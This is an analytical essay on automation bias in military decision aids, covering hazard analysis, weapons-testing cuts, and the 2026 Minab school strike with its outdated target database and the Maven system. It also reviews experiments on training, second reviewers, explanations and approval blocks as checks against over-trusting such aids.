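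Intelligence analysts use a related exercise called a key assumptions check. They write down the premises behind a judgement, ask why each must be true and consider what would make it false. The CIA has taught the method with the example of the 2002 sniper attacks around Washington, when police concentrated on a white van and the killers were driving a blue saloon car. The bad assumption is easy to identify once the case is solved, and few controlled studies have tested whether the exercise improves judgements made before the outcome is known. It is still worth an hour before a major decision. Its main weakness for auditing decision aids is that analysts examine their own premises and can't list those built into software they have never seen.

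### Hazard analysis and safety cases

Hazard analysis starts from a harm and works backwards. An engineer studying the Patriot might begin with "the battery fails to engage a Scud". One possible cause is that the radar looks in the wrong place, which could happen if it uses the wrong time. The engineer would then ask what could make the time wrong, and how wrong it would have to be. The method's advantage over test firing at targets is that these questions lead the engineer to examine the clock even if nobody suspects a fault there. The 2024 manual requires testers to do related work by evaluating the consequences of possible errors and assessing risks to the mission.

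The Dhahran example makes hazard analysis look more effective than it is, because the answer is already known. A real analysis of a large system produces hundreds of branches, and a team that believes Patriot batteries move every few hours could mark the clock error "negligible". That judgment would have been correct until the Army changed how it used the Patriot. Hazard analysis is good at finding how a known harm could happen, but it is weaker at checking whether a label means the same thing to new users, because the analysts usually know what the label meant to its designers.

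A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. It is useful because it must specify the conditions under which its claims hold. For example, a claim that the Patriot can track ballistic missiles must specify at what speeds and after how many hours of running. A reader can then ask for the evidence behind each part of the claim.

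Safety cases can also contain embedded assumptions. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the work had been fatally undermined by a general belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because the fleet had flown for some 30 years. People who already believe a system is safe tend to write a safety case that supports that belief. A safety case therefore needs a reviewer who tries to find fault with it, preferably one whose career does not depend on the system entering service.

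### Independent testing

Independent testers are supposed to check these assumptions. In the 2025 financial year, the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, judged the testing adequate in 16 of 26 system evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. Its reasons included tested systems that differed from the ones troops would receive, too little data, and unrealistic conditions on test ranges. In some cases testers had not tried every way in which troops would use the system. Testing those uses under realistic conditions directly checks assumptions about setting and users. Most of the systems were conventional weapons and equipment, so the figures don't measure how well the office would evaluate a learned model, but they do show that it often finds the test evidence insufficient.

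Testers also find poor performance. Of the 11 systems that DOT&E could assess for operational effectiveness that year, it rated four as effective. There is no comparable figure for systems developed without testers, and the sample may not be representative because the office chooses to oversee large and prominent programmes. Still, developers had presumably believed that most of the other seven worked.

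The office now has far fewer people to do this. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to drop work that the law did not require, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The order cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and ended contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. By February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on one of the Pentagon's rapid purchasing routes. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that GAO found some remaining staff handling programmes in areas of warfare where they lacked expertise.

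Hegseth's order projected savings of $300 million a year, and DOT&E argues that combining tests by contractors, developers and operational testers will find faults earlier, when they are cheaper to fix. Ding's criticism that users try military software too late lends this argument some support. But data from a contractor's tests may rest on the contractor's assumptions, and somebody outside the programme has to be free to look for them. Losing three-quarters of the posts makes that harder. In March 2026, GAO reported that the Pentagon also planned to revise its policies on weapons testing by the end of the year.

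Testers can measure how many threats a decision aid misses and how many false alarms it raises at each threshold setting, but even a large testing office cannot determine by testing which setting is right. That depends on how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one more miss, which is a judgement about lives. If a commander or a government does not make that judgement openly, a programmer will end up making it by default.

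### Logging

Logging what an aid received, what it recommended and what its users did can reveal assumptions that nobody wrote down, because the record includes conditions that no tester chose. Dhahran provides unusually clear evidence of this. The Patriot had no internal recorder, and US commanders declined to attach portable ones because they feared, reasonably in the middle of a missile campaign, that the recorders might shut the system down unexpectedly. Israeli commanders used the recorders, and their data revealed the shifting range gate.

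Probasco and colleagues recommend that units keep such records routinely, share them with people trained to analyse them, and appoint a safety officer to report incidents. They also want armed forces to publish some incident reports so other militaries and civilian users can learn from them. In 2025, CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* repeated the advice on reporting. The 2024 manual calls for monitoring after a system enters service, including timely detection of "data drift", a change in the inputs that may make the model less accurate.

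Drift detection would probably flag images of snow if a camera began sending them to a model trained on desert images. It is much less likely to flag an outdated database entry for a building whose use has changed, because the input has not drifted. The log would contain an ordinary query, a matching record and a high confidence score. To find the error, someone would have to compare the entry with a recent photograph or ask a person who knew the place.

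## Human approval of targets and the Minab school strike of 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, US forces struck a primary school in the southern town of Minab while children were in class. US records listed the building as military. US commanders promise that people approve every target, but that approval does not guarantee that anyone has compared old database entries with recent photographs.

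A person's approval is a real check only if they could have rejected the target. The reviewer needs some evidence from outside the record under review, enough time to look at it, and the freedom to take a target off the list without damaging their career. A commander who signs a list after hearing a summary of the same record takes responsibility for the strike without testing whether the record is right.

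### What the law and US policy require

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Just Security describes this rule as binding custom. Very little checking may be feasible for an air-defence crew with one minute to decide, but much more was feasible at Minab, because the target was a fixed building, the area was open to observation and unclassified satellite images already showed that the building had become a school.

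The rule does not mention machines, so a careful automated comparison of images could count towards verification, even though a hurried glance by an officer might not. Under US practice, an attack is acceptable if the attacker reasonably and in good faith believes the target is lawful. Someone who trusted a label and skipped an easy check would have trouble showing that their belief was reasonable.

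It would be hard to punish anyone for the strike. According to Just Security, a war-crimes prosecution is unlikely without proof of intent, and a charge of dereliction of duty, which covers negligence under US military law, is more realistic. Prosecutors would still have to tie the failure to a particular person, although many people in several organisations handled the target.

The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, while a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The directive covers only weapons, so it probably does not apply to a planning platform that recommends a building to a headquarters as a target.

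Defense One (2026) notes that US policy still requires humans to select all targets. But requiring an officer to select a target does not ensure that the officer verifies it. A cruise missile strike on coordinates an officer chose would satisfy the requirement even if the officer had looked only at the recommendation.

The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons leave a similar gap because they cover weapons that choose and attack targets, not software that advises a staff. Government experts have met in Geneva since 2017, and delegations have raised automation bias as a reason why a person at the controls may not be enough. A separate US-led political declaration from 2023 covers military AI more broadly. Under it, states should train the people who use or approve such systems to "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The declaration is not binding and does not include a way for states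 to tell whether the training has worked.

### How much time a review gets

US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. The White House later counted more than 13,000 US targets in 38 days, a figure cited by Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. If review teams had worked around the clock and shared the targets equally, they would have had this long for each one:

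| Review teams | 1,000 targets in 24 hours | 13,000 targets in 38 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 minutes | 4.2 minutes |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 100 | 2.4 hours | 7 hours |

These figures leave out work done in advance, which was most of the work for the first day's strikes. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post that the United States had been developing targets in Iran for decades (*Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, 2026). The Israeli military said that the two countries had spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites. By 11 March the two militaries had hit about 8,900 targets, so even 9,000 hours would have allowed only about an hour for each.

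The check that would have saved the school was quick, though. If an analyst needs ten minutes to compare a target record with a recent image, checking 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 analysts. Checking 13,000 would take about 271 analyst shifts. Even allowing for delays in getting new images, this is little work for a military that keeps dozens or even hundreds of intelligence analysts at its regional commands.

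Ten minutes would be too short for some targets. An analyst can see a wall and a painted sports field from above, but may need days to learn who now works in an office block. The number of targets could also have overwhelmed the staff, as a person familiar with the process told the Post. Still, the arithmetic does not show that people lacked time for the simplest check. Staff without time to check every target can start with those closest to homes and schools.

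Checking would have been necessary even with a low error rate. If 99% of the records had been correct, about ten of the first 1,000 targets would still have been wrong.

The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by a US Air Force officer, quotes a general who credited AI with cutting the time needed to get threat warnings to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Speed of that kind can save a crew's life. The case for approving a strike on a fixed building in seconds is much weaker, because the building can't move. Commanders could reply that surprise matters on the first day and that the people and weapons inside may leave. Those are reasons to finish checking targets before the war starts, and in this case the attackers chose the start date.

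### The dispute over Lavender

The best-known claim about hurried approval concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that lists suspected combatants. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male. The officers also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

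At 20 seconds each, one analyst could review the list in about 206 hours. If the 10% figure is right, about 3,700 people on the list did not belong there, and checking that a target is male would remove only the women among them. A man who shared a name with a fighter, or had been given a fighter's old phone, would pass the check. More time would have helped only if the analyst had used it to check something other than the target's sex.

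The Israeli military denied this account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently before an attack. Both sides agree that a person approved each target, but they disagree about what that person looked at. Records of which files analysts opened, and for how long, could settle the dispute, but the Israeli military has not published any.

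### What Maven did in the Iran campaign

The US military planned its strikes with the Maven Smart System, which combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data in one picture. Klare reports that Maven also identified the unit best placed to strike a target and proposed routes and weapons. Since late 2024 it had included Claude, Anthropic's language model, and could produce target lists by category and rank them. After a strike, it could review damage reports and generate a new list within minutes. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes public demonstrations in which a user picks a target the AI has detected, compares the available aircraft or missiles, and orders the strike from the same program.

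Accounts differ on how much Maven contributed to choosing targets. The Post's sources said that it suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 on the first day. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because when a staff has more candidates than it can study, the ranking determines which ones people look at.

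Maven replaced eight or nine separate systems, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Moving data between systems is slow, but each transfer gives another person a chance to notice an error. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British policy institute, warned that approval could become "a mere formality" if people just rely on the machine. But information in separate systems may not reach the people who need it, as happened with the best piece of evidence about the school.

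### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building was once part of a base belonging to the navy of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. A fence separating it from the rest of the base went up between 2013 and 2016. The Times examined satellite images showing that watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, a sports field appeared on the asphalt and the walls turned blue and pink. The Post dates the separating wall to 2015 and found an outdoor play area in Google Earth images from as early as 2017.

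Nobody has established exactly when the school opened. ProPublica reports that maps had marked it as a school since at least 2013, before the fence was complete. In *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data*, Ali and Stewart (2026) found from archived copies that the school had its own website by 2026. It also appeared in Iranian business listings.

In 2019 a US intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Other people reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. A change request to the organisation responsible for the entry could have corrected it, but published accounts do not reveal whether anyone sent one.

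The database, the Modernized Integrated Database, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. A more automated replacement, called MARS, is years behind schedule, and congressional auditors flagged long-standing deficiencies in the system in 2020. The problem extended beyond Iran, since some US target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

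A person familiar with the process told the Post that either the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) or the intelligence staff of Central Command, which was running the war, was probably responsible for keeping this entry current. Iran's navy had not been a priority for the DIA, which concentrated on Iranian missiles, China and North Korea. An analyst with limited time might reasonably have put off reviewing a small naval site. That became dangerous when the navy moved to the top of the target list but its records did not get the same attention.

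Planners added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack. One person familiar with the planning did not know whether the school was among them, and three others said older targets may not have received updated vetting. Intelligence officers are supposed to update old DIA data with newer imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Central Command's officers instead created coordinates from the outdated entry, according to people who had heard the investigation's preliminary findings.

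The target-development platform may have warned senior officers about old intelligence. CNN's sources said that it contained such alerts, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Common Dreams, relaying the same report, wrote that the alerts warned that information on the targets was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". Analysts could not update everything before the attack began. In July, Cohen reported in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders had bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Two sources attributed this to "expediency" in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war.

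It is unclear whether anyone asked for formal vetting, which US doctrine leaves optional, although Central Command did review its targets before the war. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. But when vetting is optional, that expectation does not prevent commanders in a hurry from skipping it.

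### The strike and the number of dead

The governor of Hormozgan province said the strike happened at about 10:45 a.m., roughly an hour after the bombing of Iran began. A satellite image taken about 15 minutes earlier shows no damage. Video from the same day shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the neighbouring base, and the United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks. Israel denied any part in the strike.

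Witness accounts disagree about the timing. Just Security describes three missiles, with enough time after the first for the principal to move pupils into a prayer room and telephone their parents before the second hit that room. A father interviewed by the Post gave a later time, after 11:20, and remembered two more blasts within about ten seconds of the first. The interval matters because the law requires attackers to stop once it becomes apparent that a target is civilian. Nobody could have reassessed the target in ten seconds, but someone might have if several minutes passed, unless the ship had already launched all the missiles.

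Published death tolls range from 156 to 182. O'Connor gives 156 dead, including 120 children, while Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said that 150 students had died. Just Security gives at least 165 dead, and the Times and the Post cite Iranian figures of at least 175. Cohen cites Iranian state media for 168 children and 14 adults. Most of these figures come from Iranian officials or state media, but even the lowest would make the strike one of the deadliest US attacks on civilians in decades.

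### Humans, AI or both

The first accounts mostly attributed the strike to people rather than software. Officials told the Times in March that new technology was an unlikely cause and that the strike probably resulted from ordinary human error. A week later, Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reached the same conclusion, citing former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. Albergotti added that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because an internet search or a closer look at satellite images would have revealed the school.

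Other accounts give the technology a larger role. Klare writes that Central Command's preliminary assessment found that the school went onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. By November, according to O'Connor, multiple media reports citing US officials had blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon was examining whether Maven had played a role, Democracy Now! reported, but it had released no findings by 26 November.

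Nearly all of this evidence comes from anonymous sources, many of whom have something to protect. Officers and the agency that maintains the database might prefer to blame each other, and Palantir wants to keep selling Maven. The accounts agree most about the outdated record, which was wrong before any AI processed it. Just Security suggests that if Maven took in the old label without verifying it, it may have given the label "a false aura of analytical confidence", which is plausible but remains a hypothesis.

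Albergotti's contrast between humans and AI is too simple. Software that searches the internet might have found the school, but software that ranks entries in a target database would repeat whatever is in the entry. The military also had image-comparison software that could detect changes to a building, but the common practice was for reviewers to send it a target only after they had noticed an anomaly themselves, so it could not catch a change they had missed.

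The same mistake can happen without AI. In 1999 an air strike in Belgrade hit the Chinese embassy and killed three people because the CIA had relied on old maps and supplied the wrong target. Military planners had assumed that the agency had verified the site. People later in the process at Minab may also have assumed that someone before them had checked.

*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) argues that the fault lies in how the Pentagon designed its decisions, and that keeping a human involved is not a solution by itself. The argument is sound, but one of its examples is not. Crootof says that the Vincennes's Aegis system mislabelled the Iranian airliner as a fighter and that the crew deferred to it, but according to the Navy's investigation, the crew misidentified the airliner themselves. More usefully, Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000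 incidents in Afghanistan, which found that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm there. Identifying targets was therefore already a weak point before Maven made the process faster.

### Which failures were automation bias

Automation bias means relying on an automated cue instead of other available evidence. Only some of the failures at Minab could fit that definition.

| Failure | Best description on current evidence |
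|---|---|
| Nobody changed the record after the conversion | Stale data |
| The 2019 note never reached the database | Unconnected systems |
| Commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence | Haste, and rejection of a correct automated warning |
| Reviewers did not notice the school | Possibly weak automation bias |
| Civilian-harm specialists had mostly gone | Staffing cuts, with an uncertain effect |

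The bypassed warnings are the clearest example in this case of people acting against the software's output, and the warnings were correct. If CNN's sources are correct, heeding them would have saved the school. This looks more like algorithm aversion than automation bias, although the reported motive was haste, not distrust.

The warnings may also have been easy to dismiss because they indicated only that a record was old, not that the building was a school. Suppose that 800 of the first 1,000 targets carried such a warning and that ten of them were wrong. An officer would be right to ignore any one warning 79 times in 80, but would attack ten wrong places by ignoring them all. The actual number of targets with warnings is unknown. If most had them, the commanders had built a war plan on data that their own system had flagged as unreliable, which is worse than missing a single alert.

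Of the people involved, those who reviewed the building are the most likely to have shown automation bias. They had evidence available that contradicted the label, and comparing the two would probably have taken minutes. The Decoder, citing the Times, reports that their imagery was seven years old, but an image from 2019 should already have shown the wall, the entrances and the play area. If the date is right, the image's age does not explain the mistake. The reviewers either looked too briefly or saw what they expected from the label, as the radiologists did when they graded mammograms after a wrong suggestion.

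Calling that automation bias also requires an automated cue. Trusting a database entry too much when an analyst typed it years ago is an ordinary human failing. The same entry becomes an automated recommendation once Maven presents it with coordinates and a priority. An investigator would need to know what was on the reviewers' screens, whether they opened the image and how long they had. If commanders had left them too little time to check the target, the fault would lie with the commanders. On the public evidence, it is close to certain that the record was out of date, but automation bias at Minab is only possible and remains unproven.

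The effect of staffing cuts is harder to judge. From 2022 the Pentagon assigned about 200 people to reducing civilian harm. Former staff told ProPublica that around 90% of that work had gone since early 2025. They also said Central Command's team fell from ten people to one before a "handful" of posts reopened for the Iran campaign. These specialists would have mapped the civilians around likely targets and updated the no-strike list. It is not publicly known whether the school was on that list.

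Former staff believe they could have made a difference. They are defending their own programme, and the school's record stayed wrong the whole time the programme was running. But the detailed mapping would have begun only when planning for a war with Iran began, and by then most of the team had gone. Demand for their work was also growing. Monitors counted 21 US strikes in Somalia in 2024 and at least 125 in the first year of President Donald Trump's second term.

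The shortage of targeting specialists began before these cuts. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism. By 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts. He still saw no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

### The missing damage review

Within a week of the attack, US analysts had completed the first two of the usual three stages of damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third stage, the DIA usually studies all the imagery and other intelligence. Cohen's sources said that as of early July nobody had ordered that stage, which they called unprecedented for such a prominent strike.

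A US official gave a different explanation, saying that the third stage was replaced by an inquiry under a general whom the Pentagon had appointed from outside Central Command. There is some logic in keeping the DIA away from a case in which its own records were in question. One of the sources replied that the third stage and the inquiry could have gone ahead at the same time, with the DIA's work serving as evidence for the inquiry.

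The sources suspected another motive. In 2025 a third-stage assessment had contradicted Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme, and the agency's director later lost the job. If analysts expect to be punished for unwelcome findings, an army will learn less from its mistakes, however good its software is.

The general submitted findings in April, and Central Command has held them since. The official attributed the delay to further work on failures that went back years. Cohen's sources complained that Central Command had also shared what investigators learned from interviews with only a handful of officers, although people still planning strikes could have used it. By early April those people had struck more than 13,000 targets, some of them presumably from the same database. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest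 risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a human or a machine decides.

### Changes to Maven since the strike

Central Command has made some changes without waiting for a published report. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, relaying Bloomberg reporting from September, says the command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the Maven system. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. The command also uses more public information about civilian activity and has tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

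Public information is probably the most useful addition. A school's website or map listing doesn't come from the target database, so it can contradict an old entry. Public sources also contain errors, and an enemy could plant a false listing to protect a real base. But a listing would only prompt the staff to look again, so a false one would usually just take up some of their time.

The new flags are less reassuring, because the old platform reportedly had warnings too. They will help only if someone has to respond to them before the targeting process can continue. It is also unclear how well Maven judges images. Air Force Times cites 2024 Pentagon data showing that Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those figures are weak evidence about the present version, because the software has changed since then and spotting a vehicle is a different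 task from deciding what a building is for.

Maven still cannot correct the authoritative database. If it flags a building as a probable school, an analyst has to change the entry by hand or ask the responsible agency to do so. Until someone does, every other system that reads the database will keep receiving the old label.

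## Measures against over-trust and what they cost

Central Command's changes to Maven after the Minab strike mostly add warnings and information. Researchers have also tested training, second reviewers, different displays and rules that make people check. Most of these take time, and any of them can lead people to reject good advice.

Even a small rise in the rejection of good advice matters, because a good aid is right much more often than it is wrong. Suppose an aid makes 950 right recommendations and 50 wrong ones, and a training course cuts the share of wrong ones that people follow from 64% to 43%. That prevents about ten errors. If the course also makes people reject an additional 1% or slightly more of the right recommendations, it causes about ten new errors. The trade may still be worth making for a strike on a building, where rejecting good advice usually means a delay, but it would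 be a bad one for a crew facing incoming missiles.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI support made a right decision ten times as likely. That figure presumably refers to odds, since someone already right more than 10% of the time could not become ten times as likely to be right. On that reading, a professional who was right half the time without help would be right 91% of the time with correct support. Wrong support made the professionals less accurate than they were alone.

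### Training

The 64% and 43% come from a second cockpit experiment by Skitka, with 144 students in 48 pairs and 48 one-person crews. The aid failed in the same ways as in the first experiment. All the students received the same warning about it, but their training differed in what it told them to do.

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Students could check the aid's instructions | 3.84 |
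| Students must check them | 3.31 |
| Students must check them, and learned about omission and commission errors | 2.59 |

Explaining the errors cut commission errors by a third. The order to check had no significant effect by itself, though the experiment, with about 32 crews in each group, could have missed a modest one. Half the crews also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction, which made no difference either.

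Skitka et al. reported in *Automation bias and errors* (2000) that none of the training reduced omission errors. A wrong instruction gives people an occasion to remember the training, but they get no such reminder when the aid fails to announce an event. Skitka et al. also did not report whether the trained students ignored more of the correct instructions, so the training's drawbacks are unknown.

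Another approach is to let people experience an aid's failures. *Check the box!* (Kupfer et al., 2023) describes earlier experiments with simulated process control, in which people who had met errors during training later checked the system more and relied on it less. But in a study by Nourani and colleagues, reviewed in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), people who saw a system's weaknesses first underestimated what it could do, although they made fewer errors with it, while those who saw its strengths first relied on it too much.

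Nourani and colleagues recommend showing trainees both the aid's correct answers and its errors, but the right proportion is hard to set. If an aid errs once in 100 cases, a realistic training session might contain no errors, while a session with ten errors in 20 cases would teach trainees to distrust a reliable aid. Instructors can include extra failures as long as they also tell trainees the true error rate and show them which kinds of cases the aid gets wrong.

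General training in AI does not make people immune to automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Doctors offered unaltered recommendations scored 84.9%, while those offered recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases scored 73.3%. If both groups did equally well on the unaltered cases, the second group scored only about 62% on the three with errors. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so it can't show how much the course helped.

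### A second person

Skitka's pairs made as many errors of each kind as students working alone. On average, crews missed about 31% of the events that the aid failed to announce. If two people each missed 31% and their misses were independent, together they would miss only about 10%.

The co-pilots also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, which simulated a real co-pilot's other duties, so many of them were probably watching the same aid and waiting for it to announce something. A parallel NASA simulation also found automation bias in pairs of professional pilots, but it had no pilots flying alone, so it can't show whether the second pilot helped.

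A second reviewer doubles the staff time for each decision, and this experiment gives little reason to expect much benefit if both reviewers watch the same screen. The money would be better spent on a reviewer who works from different evidence, for the reason shown by the earlier calculation about shared databases.

### Judging the case first

If an analyst writes down what a building looks like before seeing the aid's label, the label can't influence that description. In a study by Agudo and colleagues, reviewed by Romeo and Conti, people assessed a defendant's guilt with AI advice. Those who saw the advice before forming their own view were significantly more likely to agree with it when it was wrong.

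Buçinca and colleagues tested three "cognitive forcing" designs, which make people think before they can accept an AI's answer. The 199 participants, who were choosing substitutes for ingredients in meals, had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. Taken together, the designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than simple explanations did, and people did about as well when the suggestions were right. But participants found the designs more tiring and liked them less. Participants who enjoy demanding mental work benefited most, so the designs may be less helpful to the people who most need them.

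Making people answer before they see an aid's advice can also reduce their accuracy. Cabitza and colleagues found that radiologists and cardiologists made better diagnoses when they saw the AI's opinion first, although wrong opinions then did more harm. Doctors who answered first sometimes stuck to their own mistakes, much as Dzindolet's students relied too little on an aid that answered after they did. If an aid is far better than its users, making them answer first could lower their overall accuracy.

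In an experiment by Cao and colleagues, people who had longer to study a problem before seeing the AI's suggestion trusted their own judgement more, and people who had less time to decide afterwards were drawn more strongly towards the suggestion. Recording a first answer after a two-second glance therefore probably gives no protection against over-trust. The West Point cadets gave a first answer in every round, so their low rate of following wrong advice may not carry over to a display that shows the label immediately.

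### Dates and sources

Showing the age of the data beside a recommendation lets staff concentrate on the records most likely to be wrong. Take the earlier assumption that 99% of building labels are correct at entry and 2% of buildings change use each year. Suppose that analysts confirmed half of 1,000 records a year ago and the other half ten years ago:

| Last confirmed | Records | Wrong labels |
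|---|---|---|
| One year ago | 500 | about 15 |
| Ten years ago | 500 | about 95 |

By re-checking only the older half of the records, staff would find up to 95 of the 110 wrong labels with half the work. If they didn't have the dates and re-checked 500 records at random, they would find about 55.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether targeting staff make better decisions when they can see these dates. The failure of Skitka's "Verify" prompt is a reason for doubt, but that prompt appeared beside every instruction and gave students no clue about which ones to question, while a date does give staff a clue about which information to question. Displaying the date takes almost no extra work if the database records when someone last confirmed the building's use. If the display also names sources, it should trace each one back to its origin so that staff don't count the same database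 entry twice.

### Explanations

The evidence that explaining an aid's advice reduces over-trust is mostly disappointing, even though seeing the reasoning should help a person spot a mistake in it. Vered, Livni and colleagues, in *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, found that explanations did not reduce automation bias in a game and a simulated radiology task, and sometimes increased it. The explanations did save time and often improved accuracy, so removing them would have drawbacks too.

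Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues gave 92 radiologists heatmaps highlighting the parts of mammograms that influenced the AI. According to Romeo and Conti, the maps improved accuracy when the AI was right but encouraged over-diagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists focused on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest. Long explanations can overload people, and very short ones can hide the problem. The trade publication Digital Health Insights reports that in a study of skin diagnoses, adding an explanation also sometimes did more harm than good.

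The most useful exception in the review is a 731-participant maze-solving experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to use, because checking the answer then took less effort than working it out. A good explanation for a targeting analyst would therefore be easy to check, such as two dated photographs side by side with the changes marked.

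### Getting people to verify

Kupfer and colleagues asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to choose the best five of ten job applicants for each of two posts. A dashboard, which participants believed used AI, rated the applicants. For each post it overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one whose degree it had failed to recognise. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' detailed pages.

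One group was warned that similar systems made errors and told to check all the relevant information. Another was told that they were legally responsible for the decision and would have to justify it. The control group received only basic instructions.

| | Control | Warned of errors | Told they were responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first post | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Correct choices out of five, first post | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
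| Correct choices out of five, second post | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

The warning made people check more but did not significantly improve their choices. The control group already got more than four out of five right, which left little room for improvement. For the second post, some of the extra checking was also in the wrong place. Warned participants spent about twice as long as the control group on transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot, but the planted errors were on other pages. They still rated their own decisions more highly than the control group rated theirs, so a commander who judged the warning by staff confidence would have concluded that it worked.

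People who opened more of the detailed pages chose better, with correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.5. This doesn't prove that making someone open more pages would help, because conscientious people may both check more and choose better. Romeo and Conti still regard engagement in checking as the most promising place to intervene. Together with the failure of Skitka's "must check" order, the results suggest that staff need to know which evidence would expose an error, and that the procedure should make them record what they found there.

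Telling people they were responsible did not significantly change how much they checked or how well they chose. The attempt to make pilots feel accountable had no significant effect either, although an earlier experiment that Kupfer and colleagues cite found that responsibility for overall performance or accuracy did help. They suggest that people may do better when they answer for how they made a decision than for how it turned out. If so, a commander should ask reviewers what they looked at and when, including after strikes that went well.

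### Blocking approval

The strongest warning is one that nobody can bypass. The software would block a target from going to the commander until someone had re-checked any item older than a set limit. This would have stopped people from bypassing warnings as CNN's sources said they did at Minab, but no published test shows how well it works in targeting.

The nearest comparison is Tesla's recall of two million vehicles in December 2023, because drivers were misusing Autosteer, which helps keep a car in its lane. A software update added more alerts and eventually suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Kahn and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the effect was not yet clear, and the US road safety regulator had opened a new investigation that April. The comparison is imperfect because a driver who loses Autosteer can still drive, whereas a staff that can't approve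 a target has to wait.

A block needs an emergency override, and people under pressure will use it. One safeguard would be to count the overrides and require a named senior officer to give a reason for each. The limit also has to suit the target. If most records on a first-day target list exceeded it, commanders would probably demand a general exemption, which would make the block useless. The software should lift the block only when someone enters the date and source of new evidence, since a button marked "re-checked" would make it easy to confirm a check that nobody had done.

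Jovchevski and colleagues propose gentler friction, with tools that prompt operators to reflect on their decisions and "defeaters", reasons to doubt what the system recommends. This would suit decisions where a hard stop is too dangerous, but a prompt that appears every time may become routine, like "Verify".

### Writing a checklist for use with an aid

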